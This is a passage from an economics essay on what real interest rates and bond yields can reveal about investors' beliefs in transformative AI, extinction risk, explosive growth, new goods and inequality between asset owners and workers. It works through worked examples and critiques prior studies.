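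In the United States, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people who were pessimistic about their survival saved a smaller share of their income, even after allowing for risk preferences, cognitive ability and social background. This is a correlation, and whatever makes these people pessimistic may also make them save less.

Fear of nuclear war during the Cold War provides evidence on how a shared danger affects saving. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or more. By 1989 the figure had fallen to 29%. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), Russett and Slemrod examined whether such fears affected saving, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990 with 431 respondents. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving at all, and they planned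 to save less relative to their current saving. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

Comparisons over time and between countries gave similar results. *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?* (Russett and colleagues, 1994) combined opinion polls on nuclear war from 1948 to 1993 with a measure of expert opinion from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It found that expecting war reduced American saving in much, but not all, of the period. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared nineteen rich countries in the 1980s and found that those with more fear of war tended to save less.

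The November 2023 version of Chow and colleagues' paper misreports the sign of some of these results. It cites the 1990 surveys and the American time series as evidence that fear of war went with higher saving, which would count against the theory. According to the original abstracts, fear of war went with lower saving, so all of these studies support the theory.

The direction of the effect matters because many people would probably survive a nuclear war. If people had thought of it as a survivable disaster, fear should have made them save more. They saved less, which suggests that they expected to die or lose their savings. But none of the Cold War studies is an experiment, and nineteen countries is a small sample in which differences in pensions or the age of the population could easily explain a pattern. The theory implies that interest rates rise if frightened people save less, but the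 studies measure only saving, not how much rates rise.

### The objection that people plan only for survival

Some critics doubt that a fear of extinction makes people want to borrow. Suppose a woman believes there is an even chance that the world will end in a year. A bank offers to lend her $1,000 now, and she must repay $1,500 in a year if the world still exists. If the world ends, she dies whether or not she took the loan, and if it survives, she has lost $500. On this reasoning, she should refuse the loan, and everyone should plan for the worlds in which they survive, because nothing they do makes a difference in the others. Similarly, a card player who can win only if the next card is an ace should play as though it will be.

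The objection ignores the year before the loan is due. If she spends the $1,000, she has a better year whether or not the world then ends. Suppose she earns $50,000 a year and has logarithmic utility. The loan raises her wellbeing this year by 0.020 and lowers her expected wellbeing next year by 0.015, allowing for the even chance that she never has to repay it. She should therefore accept. In the Euler equation, the objection puts s on both sides, where it cancels, as if today's consumption counted only when the world still exists next year. The card player's rule works because only the final result of a game matters. The objection would be right if she planned to keep the $1,000 in a drawer instead of spending it.

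The objection would also hold for someone who cares only about what lasts, such as the future of a family or a charitable foundation. One version of it is evolutionary. Only lineages that survive leave descendants, so people may have inherited instincts to ignore the worlds in which everyone dies. This is possible, but the Cold War surveys give some reason to doubt it.

A stronger, more practical version of this objection is that savers may not act on the risk because they would gain little by changing their plans. Suppose a household with logarithmic utility plans to spend its wealth evenly over fifty years at an interest rate of zero. If it learns of an extinction hazard of 1% a year, its best plan is to spend 27% more at first and then cut spending by about 1% a year. But switching plans benefits the household only as much as consuming 1% more throughout the original plan. Many people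 would not rearrange their finances for that, and if most savers do nothing, the rate may rise by less than the formula predicts. A few alert investors might make up the difference, but only if they can profit from forecasting extinction.

People who take the danger seriously may also prefer to spend money on preventing extinction rather than on consumption. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, even if it were low. Money spent on safety research today is not available to lend, so if the spending is large enough, it raises the interest rate just as extra consumption would. If the research works, though, the chance of survival, s, rises, and people have more reason to save.

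## When the outcome and its date are uncertain

Investors cannot be certain that AI will make the world rich, or by what year, and this uncertainty greatly affects bond yields. In the example below, certainty of explosive growth adds almost ten percentage points to the 30-year yield, while a 10% chance of the same growth adds a third of a percentage point.

### Averaging bond prices

Suppose households have logarithmic utility (σ = 1), a time preference of 1% and an expected growth rate of 1%, so that the real interest rate is 2%. A bond that pays $1,000 in thirty years then costs $549. (Growth and interest compound continuously in this example, as in the Ramsey rule.)

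If everyone is certain that growth will jump to 30% a year in year 20, the interest rate is 2% for the first twenty years and 31% for the bond's last ten. By the time the bond matures, people will consume about 25 times as much as today, instead of the 1.35 times they would consume without the jump. The bond sells for $30, a yield of 11.7%.

Now suppose the boom has a 50% chance of happening and growth otherwise stays at 1%. The bond is worth $30 with the boom and $549 without it, so its price is the average, $290. We have to average the prices before converting to a yield, which is 4.1%.

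Averaging the two yields instead would give 6.8%, or a price of $129. The bond would be a bargain at that price, because an even chance of ordinary growth alone makes it worth $274. Investors pay one price today, before anyone knows whether the boom will come.

| Chance of the boom | Bond price | 30-year yield | Average of the two yields (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $549 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
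| 10% | $497 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 25% | $419 | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| 50% | $290 | 4.1% | 6.8% |
| 75% | $160 | 6.1% | 9.3% |
| 90% | $82 | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| 100% | $30 | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Raising the probability of the boom from 0 to 10% adds 0.3 percentage points to the yield, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 3.3. Even when the boom is 90% likely, most of the bond's price comes from the 10% chance of no boom, because that is when the holder would need the money.

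In their original essay, Chow and colleagues describe this using "risk-neutral" probabilities, which are ordinary probabilities reweighted by marginal utility. When the boom has a 50% chance of happening, it accounts for only $15 of the $290 price, so its risk-neutral probability is about 5%. An observer who inferred probabilities directly from the bond price would conclude that investors thought the boom very unlikely.

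### The ceiling on the yield effect

A more extreme boom would hardly change these figures. If the bond were worth nothing in the boom instead of $30, the yield at even odds would be 4.3% rather than 4.1%. The bond's value cannot fall below zero, which limits how much any AI outcome can raise the yield.

Let p be the probability of transformative AI before a bond matures in T years. If the bond is worthless whenever AI arrives, its price falls to 1 − p times what it would otherwise be, and its yield rises by

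−ln(1 − p)/T

This is the earlier formula for extinction risk, with 1 − p in place of the probability of survival. It also gives the upper limit for every other AI outcome. The boom in the example comes close to that limit. A 10% chance of the boom adds 0.33 percentage points to the 30-year yield, compared with a limit of 0.35, and a 50% chance adds 2.1 points, compared with a limit of 2.3.

A model can use one term for both abundance and extinction. Andrews and Farboodi assume a random date after which it no longer matters how many bonds a person owns, either because nobody is alive or because everyone already has all they want. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) also treats "doom or bliss" together. Finance theory normally rules out states in which a payment is worth nothing, because investors could then get a promise of money in those states for free. Investors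 could get such a promise here too, but they would have no use for the money.

A yield cannot show which of the two prospects investors have in mind, but comparing two bonds can show whether something else has changed. Suppose two bonds that mature on the same day cost $500 and $400. If investors come to believe there is a further 10% chance that no payment on that day will matter, the prices fall to $450 and $360, and their ratio stays at 1.25. A change in the ratio must therefore come from changed beliefs about the futures in which money still matters. Andrews and Farboodi use this reasoning to interpret the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds.

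The ceiling assumes that AI does not affect consumption today. If building data centres diverted enough resources to cut household consumption by 5% now, the 30-year yield would rise by up to another 0.17 points with logarithmic utility.

### What a yield can rule out

Conversely, if AI has raised a T-year yield by a known amount, the formula implies that the chance AI will affect the bond's value is at least 1 − e^(−T × rise). For a rise of one percentage point in the 30-year yield, the chance is at least 26%.

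It is harder to use a low yield to show that investors consider transformative AI unlikely, because that requires knowing what the yield would be without AI. For example, the US 30-year real yield was 2.75% at the end of March 2026, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much of it, if any, reflects expectations about AI.

| Chance of AI within thirty years | Yield without AI that would be consistent with 2.75% |
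|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | −4.9% |

A normal yield of −4.9% is hard to believe, so if the rest of the theory holds, investors cannot have been nearly certain of transformative AI within thirty years. But a normal yield of 0.4% is quite possible, since the same yield was −0.4% at the start of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The March 2026 yield therefore does not rule out even odds of transformative AI, let alone distinguish a 10% chance from none. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin similarly concluded only that interest rates rule out the extreme scenario over a short horizon.

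Economic models do not establish what the yield would be without AI. The model in Chow and colleagues' essay predicts a 30-year real yield of 2.8% without AI, but the actual yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's simplicity and argue that the informative result is how much AI raises the yield. That is reasonable for large effects, but the 1.2-point gap is as big as the effect of a 30% chance of AI.

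### When the arrival date is uncertain

If people were certain of a boom, its date would greatly affect long yields. In the example, the 30-year yield would be 26% if the boom started in year 5 and 11.7% if it started in year 20. If the odds of a boom were even, its date would have almost no effect on the 30-year yield but a large effect on shorter ones.

| Belief | 5-year yield | 10-year yield | 20-year yield | 30-year yield |
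|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of a boom from year 5 | 2.0% | 6.8% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Even chance of a boom from year 20 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.1% |

The first row declines after ten years because, as with extinction risk, a longer-term yield averages the same danger over more years. The 10-year yield is therefore a better indicator than the 30-year yield of whether investors expect transformative AI soon.

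Forecasters usually spread the probability of transformative AI's arrival over many years. Chow and colleagues' essay uses the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecasts, which give transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. The calculation assumes a 15% chance that AI kills everyone when it arrives and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. With logarithmic utility, these assumptions raise the 30-year real rate from 2.8% to 5.9%.

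Cotra's yearly chances add up to about 63% over thirty years. At that probability the ceiling is 3.3 points, or slightly more with yearly compounding, and the model's 3.1 points are close to it. This explains why the predicted rate moved only from 5.8% to 6.3% when Chow and colleagues changed the chance that AI is unaligned from 0% to 100%. Even if AI is aligned, most booms in the model begin long enough before the bond matures to make it nearly worthless.

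With lower probabilities the effect shrinks quickly. A 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points, and a 10% chance adds 0.5.

The essay's largest figures depend on its assumption that the yearly chance of transformative AI stays constant. In the model, an even chance by 2027 adds 13.0 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and an even chance by 2032 adds 6.5. Chow and colleagues take this as strong evidence that investors rejected such early dates. But a constant yearly chance also makes the total chance over thirty years about 98% in the first case and 88% in the second. An investor might instead give even odds to two outcomes, that AI succeeds within five years or that it hits a barrier lasting decades. That belief could add no more than 2.3 points to the 30-year yield.

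The 10-year yield is better evidence against that belief, because the belief would raise the yield by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, and the US 10-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. The essay's conclusion about very early dates therefore still holds, provided that bond prices reflect investors' beliefs and investors did not also fear becoming much poorer.

### Precautionary saving

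Ordinary doubt about growth, like the risk of a survivable disaster, lowers the real rate by causing precautionary saving, the extra saving people do because the future is uncertain. In the earlier two-year example, the rate is 3.0% when next year's income is certain to be 102. If that income is equally likely to be 92 or 112, the average is still 102, but the rate falls to 2.0%. This is because an extra unit of income is worth more to a household at 92 than at 102, and that increase in value is larger than the decrease at 112.

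Chow and colleagues give a formula for the case in which consumption growth is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve with average g and variance Var. The average of marginal utility is then higher than it would be at average growth, by a factor of e^(Var/(2σ²)). The Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

In the example with incomes of 92 and 112, the variance term explains about half of the one-point fall. The other half comes from g, because average logarithmic growth drops from 2.0% to 1.5% even though average income is unchanged.

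With σ = 0.5, one extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by 2 points. An increase in the standard deviation of growth from 2% to 10% lowers it by about 1.9 points. An AI boom that did both would leave the rate almost unchanged.

A lower σ strengthens both effects, but the variance term grows faster because it depends on the square of σ. With σ = 1, the same two changes add 1 point to the interest rate and subtract 0.5. With σ = 0.1, the value that fits British mortgages, they add 10 points and subtract 48. A low σ therefore makes the predicted rise in interest rates larger only if AI does not make growth much less predictable.

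The effect of uncertainty also depends on whether it lasts. If growth varies independently from year to year, good and bad years partly cancel, and the variance term is the same for every maturity. If people are unsure about the permanent growth rate, an error in either direction accumulates. In the model of Andrews and Farboodi, the variance term is then multiplied by the number of years over which the uncertain growth rate applies. With σ = 0.5 and a standard deviation of two percentage points for the permanent rate, the variance term lowers a 10-year yield by 0.8 percentage points and a 30-year yield by 2.4. The larger effect at 30 years makes this uncertainty recognisable in bond prices, because higher expected growth or a higher extinction hazard would raise both yields equally.

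Some evidence suggests that precautionary saving affects real interest rates in practice. Pflueger, Siriwardane and Sunderam (2017), in *Does Precautionary Savings Drive the Real Interest Rate?*, measured it indirectly through the prices of very volatile shares, on the reasoning that cautious investors avoid these shares and want safe assets. This measure explained 41% of the variation in the one-year real rate. The rate had little relation to observable measures of the amount of risk, which suggests that attitudes towards risk were changing instead. If so, AI could lower rates by making people more fearful, even if their growth forecasts stayed the same. But the study concerns one-year rates, and a correlation with share prices is only indirect evidence about saving.

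### When the lognormal formula misleads

The lognormal formula works well for small, roughly symmetrical uncertainty about growth. A small chance of an enormous boom is neither.

In the 30-year example, a 10% chance of the boom raises the yield from 2.0% to 2.3%. Putting the average and variance of consumption growth over the thirty years into the formula gives 1.7%, which wrongly implies that the chance of a boom lowers the yield.

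The error arises because the bell curve is symmetric, so a curve wide enough to include the boom also includes disasters of a similar size. In this case it implies a 7% chance that in thirty years people will consume less than half as much as they do today. The original belief included no such disaster, but households in the formula still save to protect themselves against one.

In this theory, a chance of becoming richer, with no chance of becoming poorer, can only raise the real rate. The safe method for such beliefs is to list the possible outcomes, work out the bond's value in each, and average the values.

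### A boom or a collapse

Some people, however, fear a collapse, or at least decades without growth. Chow and colleagues' essay tests the milder case, stagnation. With a 20% chance that the economy stops growing by 2053, Cotra's forecasts raise the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points instead of 3.1. Chow and colleagues consider 20% unrealistically high. The philosopher William MacAskill has given stagnation a 35% chance, as one of four paths that civilisation might take, while one group of forecasters put it at 5%.

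If consumption could fall, a much smaller chance of a bad outcome would cancel the effect of a possible boom. In the 30-year example, the bond is worth $549 with ordinary growth, $741 with no growth for thirty years, and $1,482 if consumption falls to half of today's level. It takes a 27% chance of no growth to cancel the effect of a 10% chance of the boom, but only a 5.6% chance that consumption halves. With σ = 0.5, a 1.6% chance of halving would be enough.

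The effects are unequal because marginal utility can fall only to zero when people become rich, but has no upper limit when they become poor. So no yield can prove that investors think a boom is unlikely. The yield would stay at 2% if investors saw a 99% chance of the boom and a 1% chance that consumption would fall to about a seventieth of today's level. Hardly anyone believes this, but the yield would also stay at 2% if investors saw a 50% chance of the boom and a 28% chance that consumption would halve.

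In an online reply to this objection, one of the essay's authors agreed that interest rates are consistent with some probability of transformative AI and a possibly smaller probability of "a second dark age". The author thought a dark age unlikely and could suggest only two causes, a sharp slowdown in innovation or an unexpectedly fast fall in birth rates. But investors can have reason to save as a precaution without expecting a worldwide decline, if they fear that their own consumption will fall. For example, a worker might expect AI to take his job while enriching other people.

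Share prices could help distinguish these beliefs from a lack of interest in AI. As in Barro's model of disasters, fear of a collapse would widen the gap between the expected return on shares and the return on safe bonds, but expecting ordinary growth would not.

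## Whether greater wealth makes an extra dollar worth less

Every estimate so far of how a boom would affect interest rates assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to people once they are richer. This is hard to dispute at any one moment but less certain over decades, because the things a dollar can buy also change.

### Better goods and new goods

Decker objects that people may save more for a rich future if a dollar will then buy better or entirely new goods. Televisions, for example, have become cheaper and much better, and Decker imagines a world in which prices stay the same while quality greatly improves.

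By itself, better quality makes people want to save more only if their elasticity of intertemporal substitution (σ) is above 1. Suppose every good becomes twice as good at the same price, so that one new unit is worth two old ones. An extra dollar then buys twice as much as before, but people are already consuming twice as much, so they value each addition less. With logarithmic utility (σ = 1), the two effects cancel and an extra dollar is worth the same as before. It is worth less if σ is below 1 and more if σ is above 1.

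Entirely new kinds of goods provide a stronger case. The economist Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society of Mongol herders whose only consumption good is horses. A herder's wellbeing rises as he acquires more horses, but only towards a ceiling, because there is a limit to what anyone can do with horses. A middle-class American today is probably better off than a herder with any number of horses, so new products must have raised the ceiling. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who had an enormous fortune but died of an infection in 1836, when there were no antibiotics to buy.

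### How a growing range of goods lowers the rate

In Trammell's model, a household spends C dollars on L different goods that all have the same price. Its wellbeing is the sum of what it gets from each good. Because the household tires of each good separately, it does best to spend C/L on each.

A household with $100 and ten goods to choose from spends $10 on each. If its budget doubles but the range of goods stays the same, it spends $20 on each, so an extra dollar is worth less. If the range doubles too, it spends $10 on each of the twenty goods. Its wellbeing has doubled, but an extra dollar is worth as much as at the start.

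Marginal utility therefore depends on consumption per good, C/L. If consumption grows at a rate g and the range of goods at a rate n, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + (g − n)/σ

Here σ measures how slowly marginal utility falls when people consume more of the same goods. Trammell assumes that it is below 1, which is what puts a ceiling on the wellbeing from each good. With ρ at 1% and σ at 0.5, the formula gives these rates:

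| Growth of consumption | Growth of the range of goods | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 30% | 1% | 59% |
| 30% | 15% | 31% |
| 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 30% | 32% | −3% |

An economist who observed 2% growth and a 3% interest rate but ignored new goods would conclude that σ was 1 when it was actually 0.5. This could explain part of the disagreement about σ. The British mortgage estimate of about 0.1 covers only a few years, when the range of goods hardly changed, whereas Chow and colleagues' estimate of 1.9 is based on growth forecasts, which include any new goods that growth brings.

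The model works only if new goods are poor substitutes for old ones. Since Paul Romer's work in 1990, economists adding new products to growth models have usually assumed instead that enough of the old goods can make up for any missing new one. A new product then has the same effect as a larger quantity of the old ones, and marginal utility falls as usual. Trammell accepts that both kinds of product exist, so L should count only those different enough to raise the ceiling.

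Scanlon (2019), in *New goods and asset prices*, makes a similar distinction between product groups and the brands within them. In that model, growth in the number of product groups raises future marginal utility, so people save more and the safe interest rate falls. Variation in the growth of brands and quality makes consumption riskier, which widens the gap between the expected return on shares and the return on safe bonds.

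### Saving for a treatment that does not yet exist

Suppose a woman is losing her sight from a disease that no doctor can treat. She earns $50,000 this year and expects to earn $100,000 in twenty years. For simplicity, only those two years count, she has no time preference, and her utility from all her spending apart from treatment is logarithmic.

Suppose the interest rate is zero. If she expects no treatment ever to exist, she would borrow $25,000 and spend $75,000 in each year. Now suppose she learns that in twenty years a treatment will be available for $80,000, and she wants it enough to give up most other spending. Paying for it out of that year's income would leave her with $20,000. She therefore saves $15,000 this year, as Decker predicts, so that she has $35,000 for everything else in each year.

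In an AI boom, however, she might earn $1 million in twenty years. After paying for the treatment, she would still have $920,000, so she would want to borrow heavily today. At an interest rate of zero, she would save only if the treatment cost more than the rise in her income.

If everyone were in her position, the interest rate would settle where she wanted neither to borrow nor to save:

| Income in twenty years | Price of the treatment | Left for other spending | Yearly real interest rate |
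|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not available | $100,000 | 3.5% |
| $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | −4.5% |
| $1,000,000 | Not available | $1,000,000 | 16.2% |
| $1,000,000 | $80,000 | $920,000 | 15.7% |
| $1,000,000 | $980,000 | $20,000 | −4.5% |

Halperin gave much the same answer in a September 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. He agreed that life extension and similar products would be a reason to save, but he said that if AI makes incomes grow by 30% a year, people should be able to afford these products without having saved.

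This reply is convincing for products that are cheap relative to future incomes. Rothschild would have had no reason to save for antibiotics even if he had known they were coming, because a course of them costs very little. A new good can add greatly to wellbeing without making an extra dollar more valuable. The reply is weaker for goods that stay scarce, as in the table's last row, and for goods that people can keep buying more of. When someone suggested online that longer lives would raise marginal utility, Trammell agreed that they could, depending among other things on the cost of adding a century to a person's life and how much more a second century would cost. If each further year cost more than the last, even very rich people would have a use for another dollar.

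### New goods in past growth

Trammell does not think that new goods reverse the effect of growth on interest rates. In the same online exchange, he judged that they have historically made marginal utility fall considerably less as people grow richer, but have not stopped it from falling, and he expected the same in an AI boom. He also thought that most investors who expected AI to speed up their own consumption growth would expect an extra dollar to be worth less to them. He concluded that interest rates do not directly reveal investors' beliefs about AI, but that a low rate is still evidence that most investors do not expect it soon.

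Halperin, who considers this one of the two or three best objections to the theory, also answered it with historical evidence from about 60 countries. Higher growth has gone together with higher real interest rates, he said, even though growth was bringing new goods throughout.

The historical evidence is decisive only if AI brings new goods in roughly the same proportion as past growth did. Halperin conceded that AI might favour new goods, and knew of no definitive study of how much past growth came from new goods and how much from larger quantities of old ones. But in Trammell's model, a boom would still push the real rate to 31% even if the range of goods grew by 15% a year instead of 1%. To cancel the boom's effect on the rate, the number of truly different goods would have to double about every two and a half years for as long as the boom lasted.

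Trammell and Jones use past interest rates to estimate roughly how fast the value of an extra dollar, or marginal utility, has fallen. They do this by applying the Euler equation in reverse. Between 1980 and 2024, the real interest rate in their data averaged 1.9% a year. (They add one percentage point to the yield on short-term US government debt because investors accept a lower yield on an asset so convenient to hold.) With time preference at 1%, marginal utility must have fallen by 0.9% a year, or by about a third over the whole period. Without new goods, consumption growth of 2% a year and a σ of 1 would have cut it by almost 60%. These figures fit Trammell's view that marginal utility has fallen, but by less than the standard rule implies.

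The same calculation for the longer period from 1940 to 2024 implies that marginal utility did not fall. But that period includes the 1940s, when lenders lost 3.9% a year after inflation, which they can hardly have expected. Lenders may also have accepted low rates for reasons unrelated to new goods. For example, they may have been saving in case of a catastrophe that never came, as Trammell notes in *Utility Growth and the VSL* (VSL is the value of a statistical life, a measure of what people will pay for safety). If so, marginal utility fell faster than interest rates suggest.

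Decker's objection could affect yields even if investors think it is probably wrong. In the earlier 30-year example, a 10% chance of a boom raises the yield by about a third of a percentage point. A separate 10% chance that new goods will double what a dollar would otherwise be worth lowers the yield by almost the same amount. An investor who accepted both probabilities would pay roughly the ordinary price for the bond.

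### What price indices miss

New goods also make "real" interest rates harder to define. An inflation-linked bond protects its owner's purchasing power, which statisticians can measure only by comparing goods from different years.

Growth in real consumption is the average of the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. If a good makes up 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2% to real consumption. A new good has no earlier quantity to compare with, so William Nordhaus proposed calculating how much income people would need without the good to be as well off as they are with it. This is simple for a loaf of bread twice the usual size, because people could have bought two ordinary loaves instead. But if a herder would rather have a smartphone and a few horses than an unlimited number of horses, no amount of income would make up for not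 having the smartphone.

Measured growth can even slow because people have become better off. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, households spend a growing share of their budgets on music. Measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, although people have just as much food as they would have without music.

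Estimates of past progress depend heavily on how economists handle this problem. Greenwood and Uysal (2004), in *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy*, allow for new consumer goods and find that American welfare grew by at least 1.5% a year between 1800 and 2000, and perhaps by as much as 10%, depending on the measure. Trammell expects that machines will probably automate all production, but he sees only an even chance that measured growth will ever exceed about ten times its present rate, which is roughly the 30% benchmark for explosive growth. AI could therefore transform people's lives without measured growth reaching that benchmark.

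Ordinary errors in a price index matter little for the theory. Suppose the index misses improvements in quality and so overstates inflation by one percentage point a year. An inflation-linked bond with a measured real yield of 2% then has a true real yield of 3%, because its payments are adjusted for more inflation than actually occurred. True consumption growth is also one point higher than measured growth. If σ is 1, the two errors cancel, and the Ramsey rule still holds for the measured figures.

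New goods that raise the ceiling on wellbeing are a deeper problem, because they prevent any index from being correct over long periods. Trammell and Jones avoid this problem by using nominal interest rates. A nominal rate of 5% with a time preference of 1% implies that people expect an ordinary dollar to lose about 4% of its value to them each year, through some mixture of inflation, greater wealth and new goods. Bond prices reflect how much investors value future dollars, even if the range of goods changes. An economist needs a further assumption about new goods to turn that value into a growth forecast.

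### Comparison with others and with one's own past

A future dollar could also keep its value because people compare themselves with others. Economists call this external habit, or "keeping up with the Joneses", and Trammell cites a 1994 model of it by Jordi Galí. Someone whose income tripled might have little use for another dollar, but if the neighbours' incomes also tripled, that person could still use it to compete with them.

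The effect on interest rates depends on what people compare. If they care only about the dollar gap between their own consumption and their neighbours', an extra $1,000 improves a household's position by $1,000, whether its neighbours consume $50,000 or $500,000. A dollar is then worth as much in a rich future as today, and growth that everyone shares leaves the real rate at ρ.

But if people care about the gap as a percentage, the extra $1,000 gives a lead of 2% in the first case and 0.2% in the second. The value of an extra dollar then falls in proportion as everyone's consumption rises, and the real rate is ρ + g, whatever σ is. The percentage version seems more realistic, because it costs more to have the largest house in a street of mansions than in a street of cottages. Most people also want some things for their own sake, such as warmth and good health, so even in the dollar version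 shared growth would probably raise the rate somewhat.

People also get used to their own standard of living, which economists call internal habit. Suppose wellbeing depends on how far this year's consumption exceeds half of last year's. If consumption grows by 30% a year, from 100 to 130 to 169, the excess also grows by 30%, from 80 in the second year to 104 in the third. Marginal utility therefore falls as fast as it would without the habit, and the Ramsey rule still holds.

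Internal habit makes the effect larger when growth suddenly speeds up. Suppose consumption has been steady at 100, with a habitual standard of 50, and then jumps to 130. The excess over the old standard rises from 50 to 80, or by 60%. Marginal utility falls further than it would without habits, so households with habits would be even more eager to borrow before the jump.

### If only extinction affects rates

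New goods, neighbours and habits matter only to people who are alive, so none of these objections weakens the link between extinction risk and interest rates. In Trammell's version of the Ramsey rule, the extinction hazard h is simply added:

r = ρ + h + (g − n)/σ

If new goods exactly cancelled the effect of growth, bond yields would respond only to the risk of extinction. Cotra's forecasts and the 15% chance of unaligned AI in Chow and colleagues' essay together imply about a 9.5% chance of extinction within thirty years. That would raise the 30-year real yield by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points when growth counts as well. Such a small effect would be very hard to detect, so we could infer almost nothing from low yields about whether investors expected transformative AI.

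## Whose consumption rises, and who sets the price of bonds

AI could double the world's consumption and still make many people poorer. Most calculations so far treated the economy as one representative household, so any rise in total consumption also made bond buyers richer. But AI might enrich the owners of AI companies while replacing workers who keep their savings in government bonds. Those workers would have a reason to save more, which could lower the real interest rate.

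### Income risk that nobody insures

Unequal incomes alone do not remove the link between growth and interest rates. In the two-year example, precautionary saving cut the rate from 3.0% to 2.0% when next year's income could be about 10% above or below its average of 102. The rate is also 2.0% if that average is certain but half the households will receive 10% more and half 10% less, provided that households don't know which half they will be in and cannot insure against the risk.

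If average income next year is 130 instead, and income could still turn out 10% higher or lower, the rate is 30.0%, compared with 31.3% without the risk. The risk lowers the rate slightly in both cases, but growth raises it by almost as much as it would without the risk.

Werning (2016), in *Incomplete Markets and Aggregate Demand*, derived a general version of this result for an economy in which people can neither borrow nor hold outside assets. As long as the risk to each household's income does not vary with the economy's total output, total consumption and the interest rate are related just as they would be with a representative agent. Only the discount factor differs. Chow and colleagues write the resulting Ramsey rule as

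r = ρ + g/σ − γ

where γ depends on the uninsured risk facing the "marginal saver", the household that most wants to save. With logarithmic utility, Werning shows, the result also holds when people can borrow and own assets. In other cases consumption probably becomes more sensitive to interest rates. That would work like a higher elasticity of intertemporal substitution (σ), so the same growth would raise the rate by less.

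The benchmark fails if the boom changes the risk. Suppose average income rises to 130, but half the households will receive 69 and the other half 191. The rate is then 2.4%, only slightly above the 2.0% without the boom, because every household fears being in the half that receives 69.

Chow and colleagues also discuss a more general formula, due to Auclert, Rognlie and Straub, in which some people's incomes respond more than others' to total output. They conclude that higher growth still raises the real rate. This is right if the marginal saver's income rises with total output. If AI replaces the marginal saver's work, the formula should use the growth rate of their consumption, which may be negative.

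### A boom for owners and a slump for workers

In an example economy with two kinds of household, owners hold all the shares, while workers live on wages and can save only by buying safe bonds. This year the workers consume 60 units in total and the owners 40. Everyone is certain that in ten years AI will have doubled total consumption from 100 to 200 units and taken over much of the workers' work, leaving the workers with 48 units to consume and the owners with 152. Utility is logarithmic, time preference is 1% a year, and for simplicity only these two years count.

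Each group would be content neither to save nor to borrow at a different interest rate:

| Household | Change in consumption over ten years | Yearly real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | −20% | −1.2% |
| Representative agent | +100% | 8.3% |
| Owners | +280% | 15.4% |

Without AI, and with ordinary growth of 2% a year for everyone, all three rates would be 3.0%.

Workers would pay up to 1.13 units today for a bond that pays one unit in ten years, while owners would pay only 0.24. So the owners sell the workers any bonds they have and would like to borrow by selling more. If they cannot borrow, the workers' valuation sets the price and the real interest rate is −1.2%, more than four percentage points below normal, even though the economy is about to double in size.

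Owners in this economy still want to smooth their consumption, but this affects the return on shares. They will hold shares only if shares earn about 15.4% a year. The equity premium (the extra return on shares over safe bonds) is therefore about 17 percentage points, even though nothing in the example is risky.

If AI is only a possibility, the two groups' rates are closer together. The next table assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year for everyone if AI does not arrive.

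| Chance of AI within ten years | Rate at which workers are content | Rate at which owners are content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| 100% | −1.2% | 15.4% |

If workers set the price of bonds, a 10% chance puts the yield half a percentage point below normal. That gap would be hard to distinguish from the effects of the many other things that move yields.

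A risk of extinction still raises the real rate, whichever group sets it. Only the effect of growth changes sign.

### Shareholders and bondholders in Maresca's 2026 model

In 2026 Caleb Maresca, whose earlier model appeared above, built a full asset-pricing model with different kinds of household in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. When AI can automate most human labour, the baseline version has economic growth rising from 2% to 11% a year, the safe interest rate falling to near zero, and the equity premium growing from 6% to over 20%. At 11% growth, the Ramsey rule would put the safe rate at 12%, with σ at 1 and time preference at 1%. A Marginal Revolution post of the same title reproduces the paper's abstract.

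In Andrews and Farboodi's account, AI shifts wealth towards people who invest in risky assets, such as shares. The people who price safe bonds may receive none of these capital gains, and their labour may lose value as machines take over their work. Their consumption can then fall while total consumption rises. As in the two-group example, they want to save and accept a low return on a safe asset.

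In the model, AI lowers bond yields at every maturity, but only slightly, even if it spreads very quickly. A low long-term yield would then be weak evidence of whether investors expect transformative AI. A small effect makes sense if the normal safe rate is only two or three per cent, because a fall to near zero would lower it by at most two or three percentage points. The yield on a long bond would fall by less, because it also reflects rates in the years before AI arrives.

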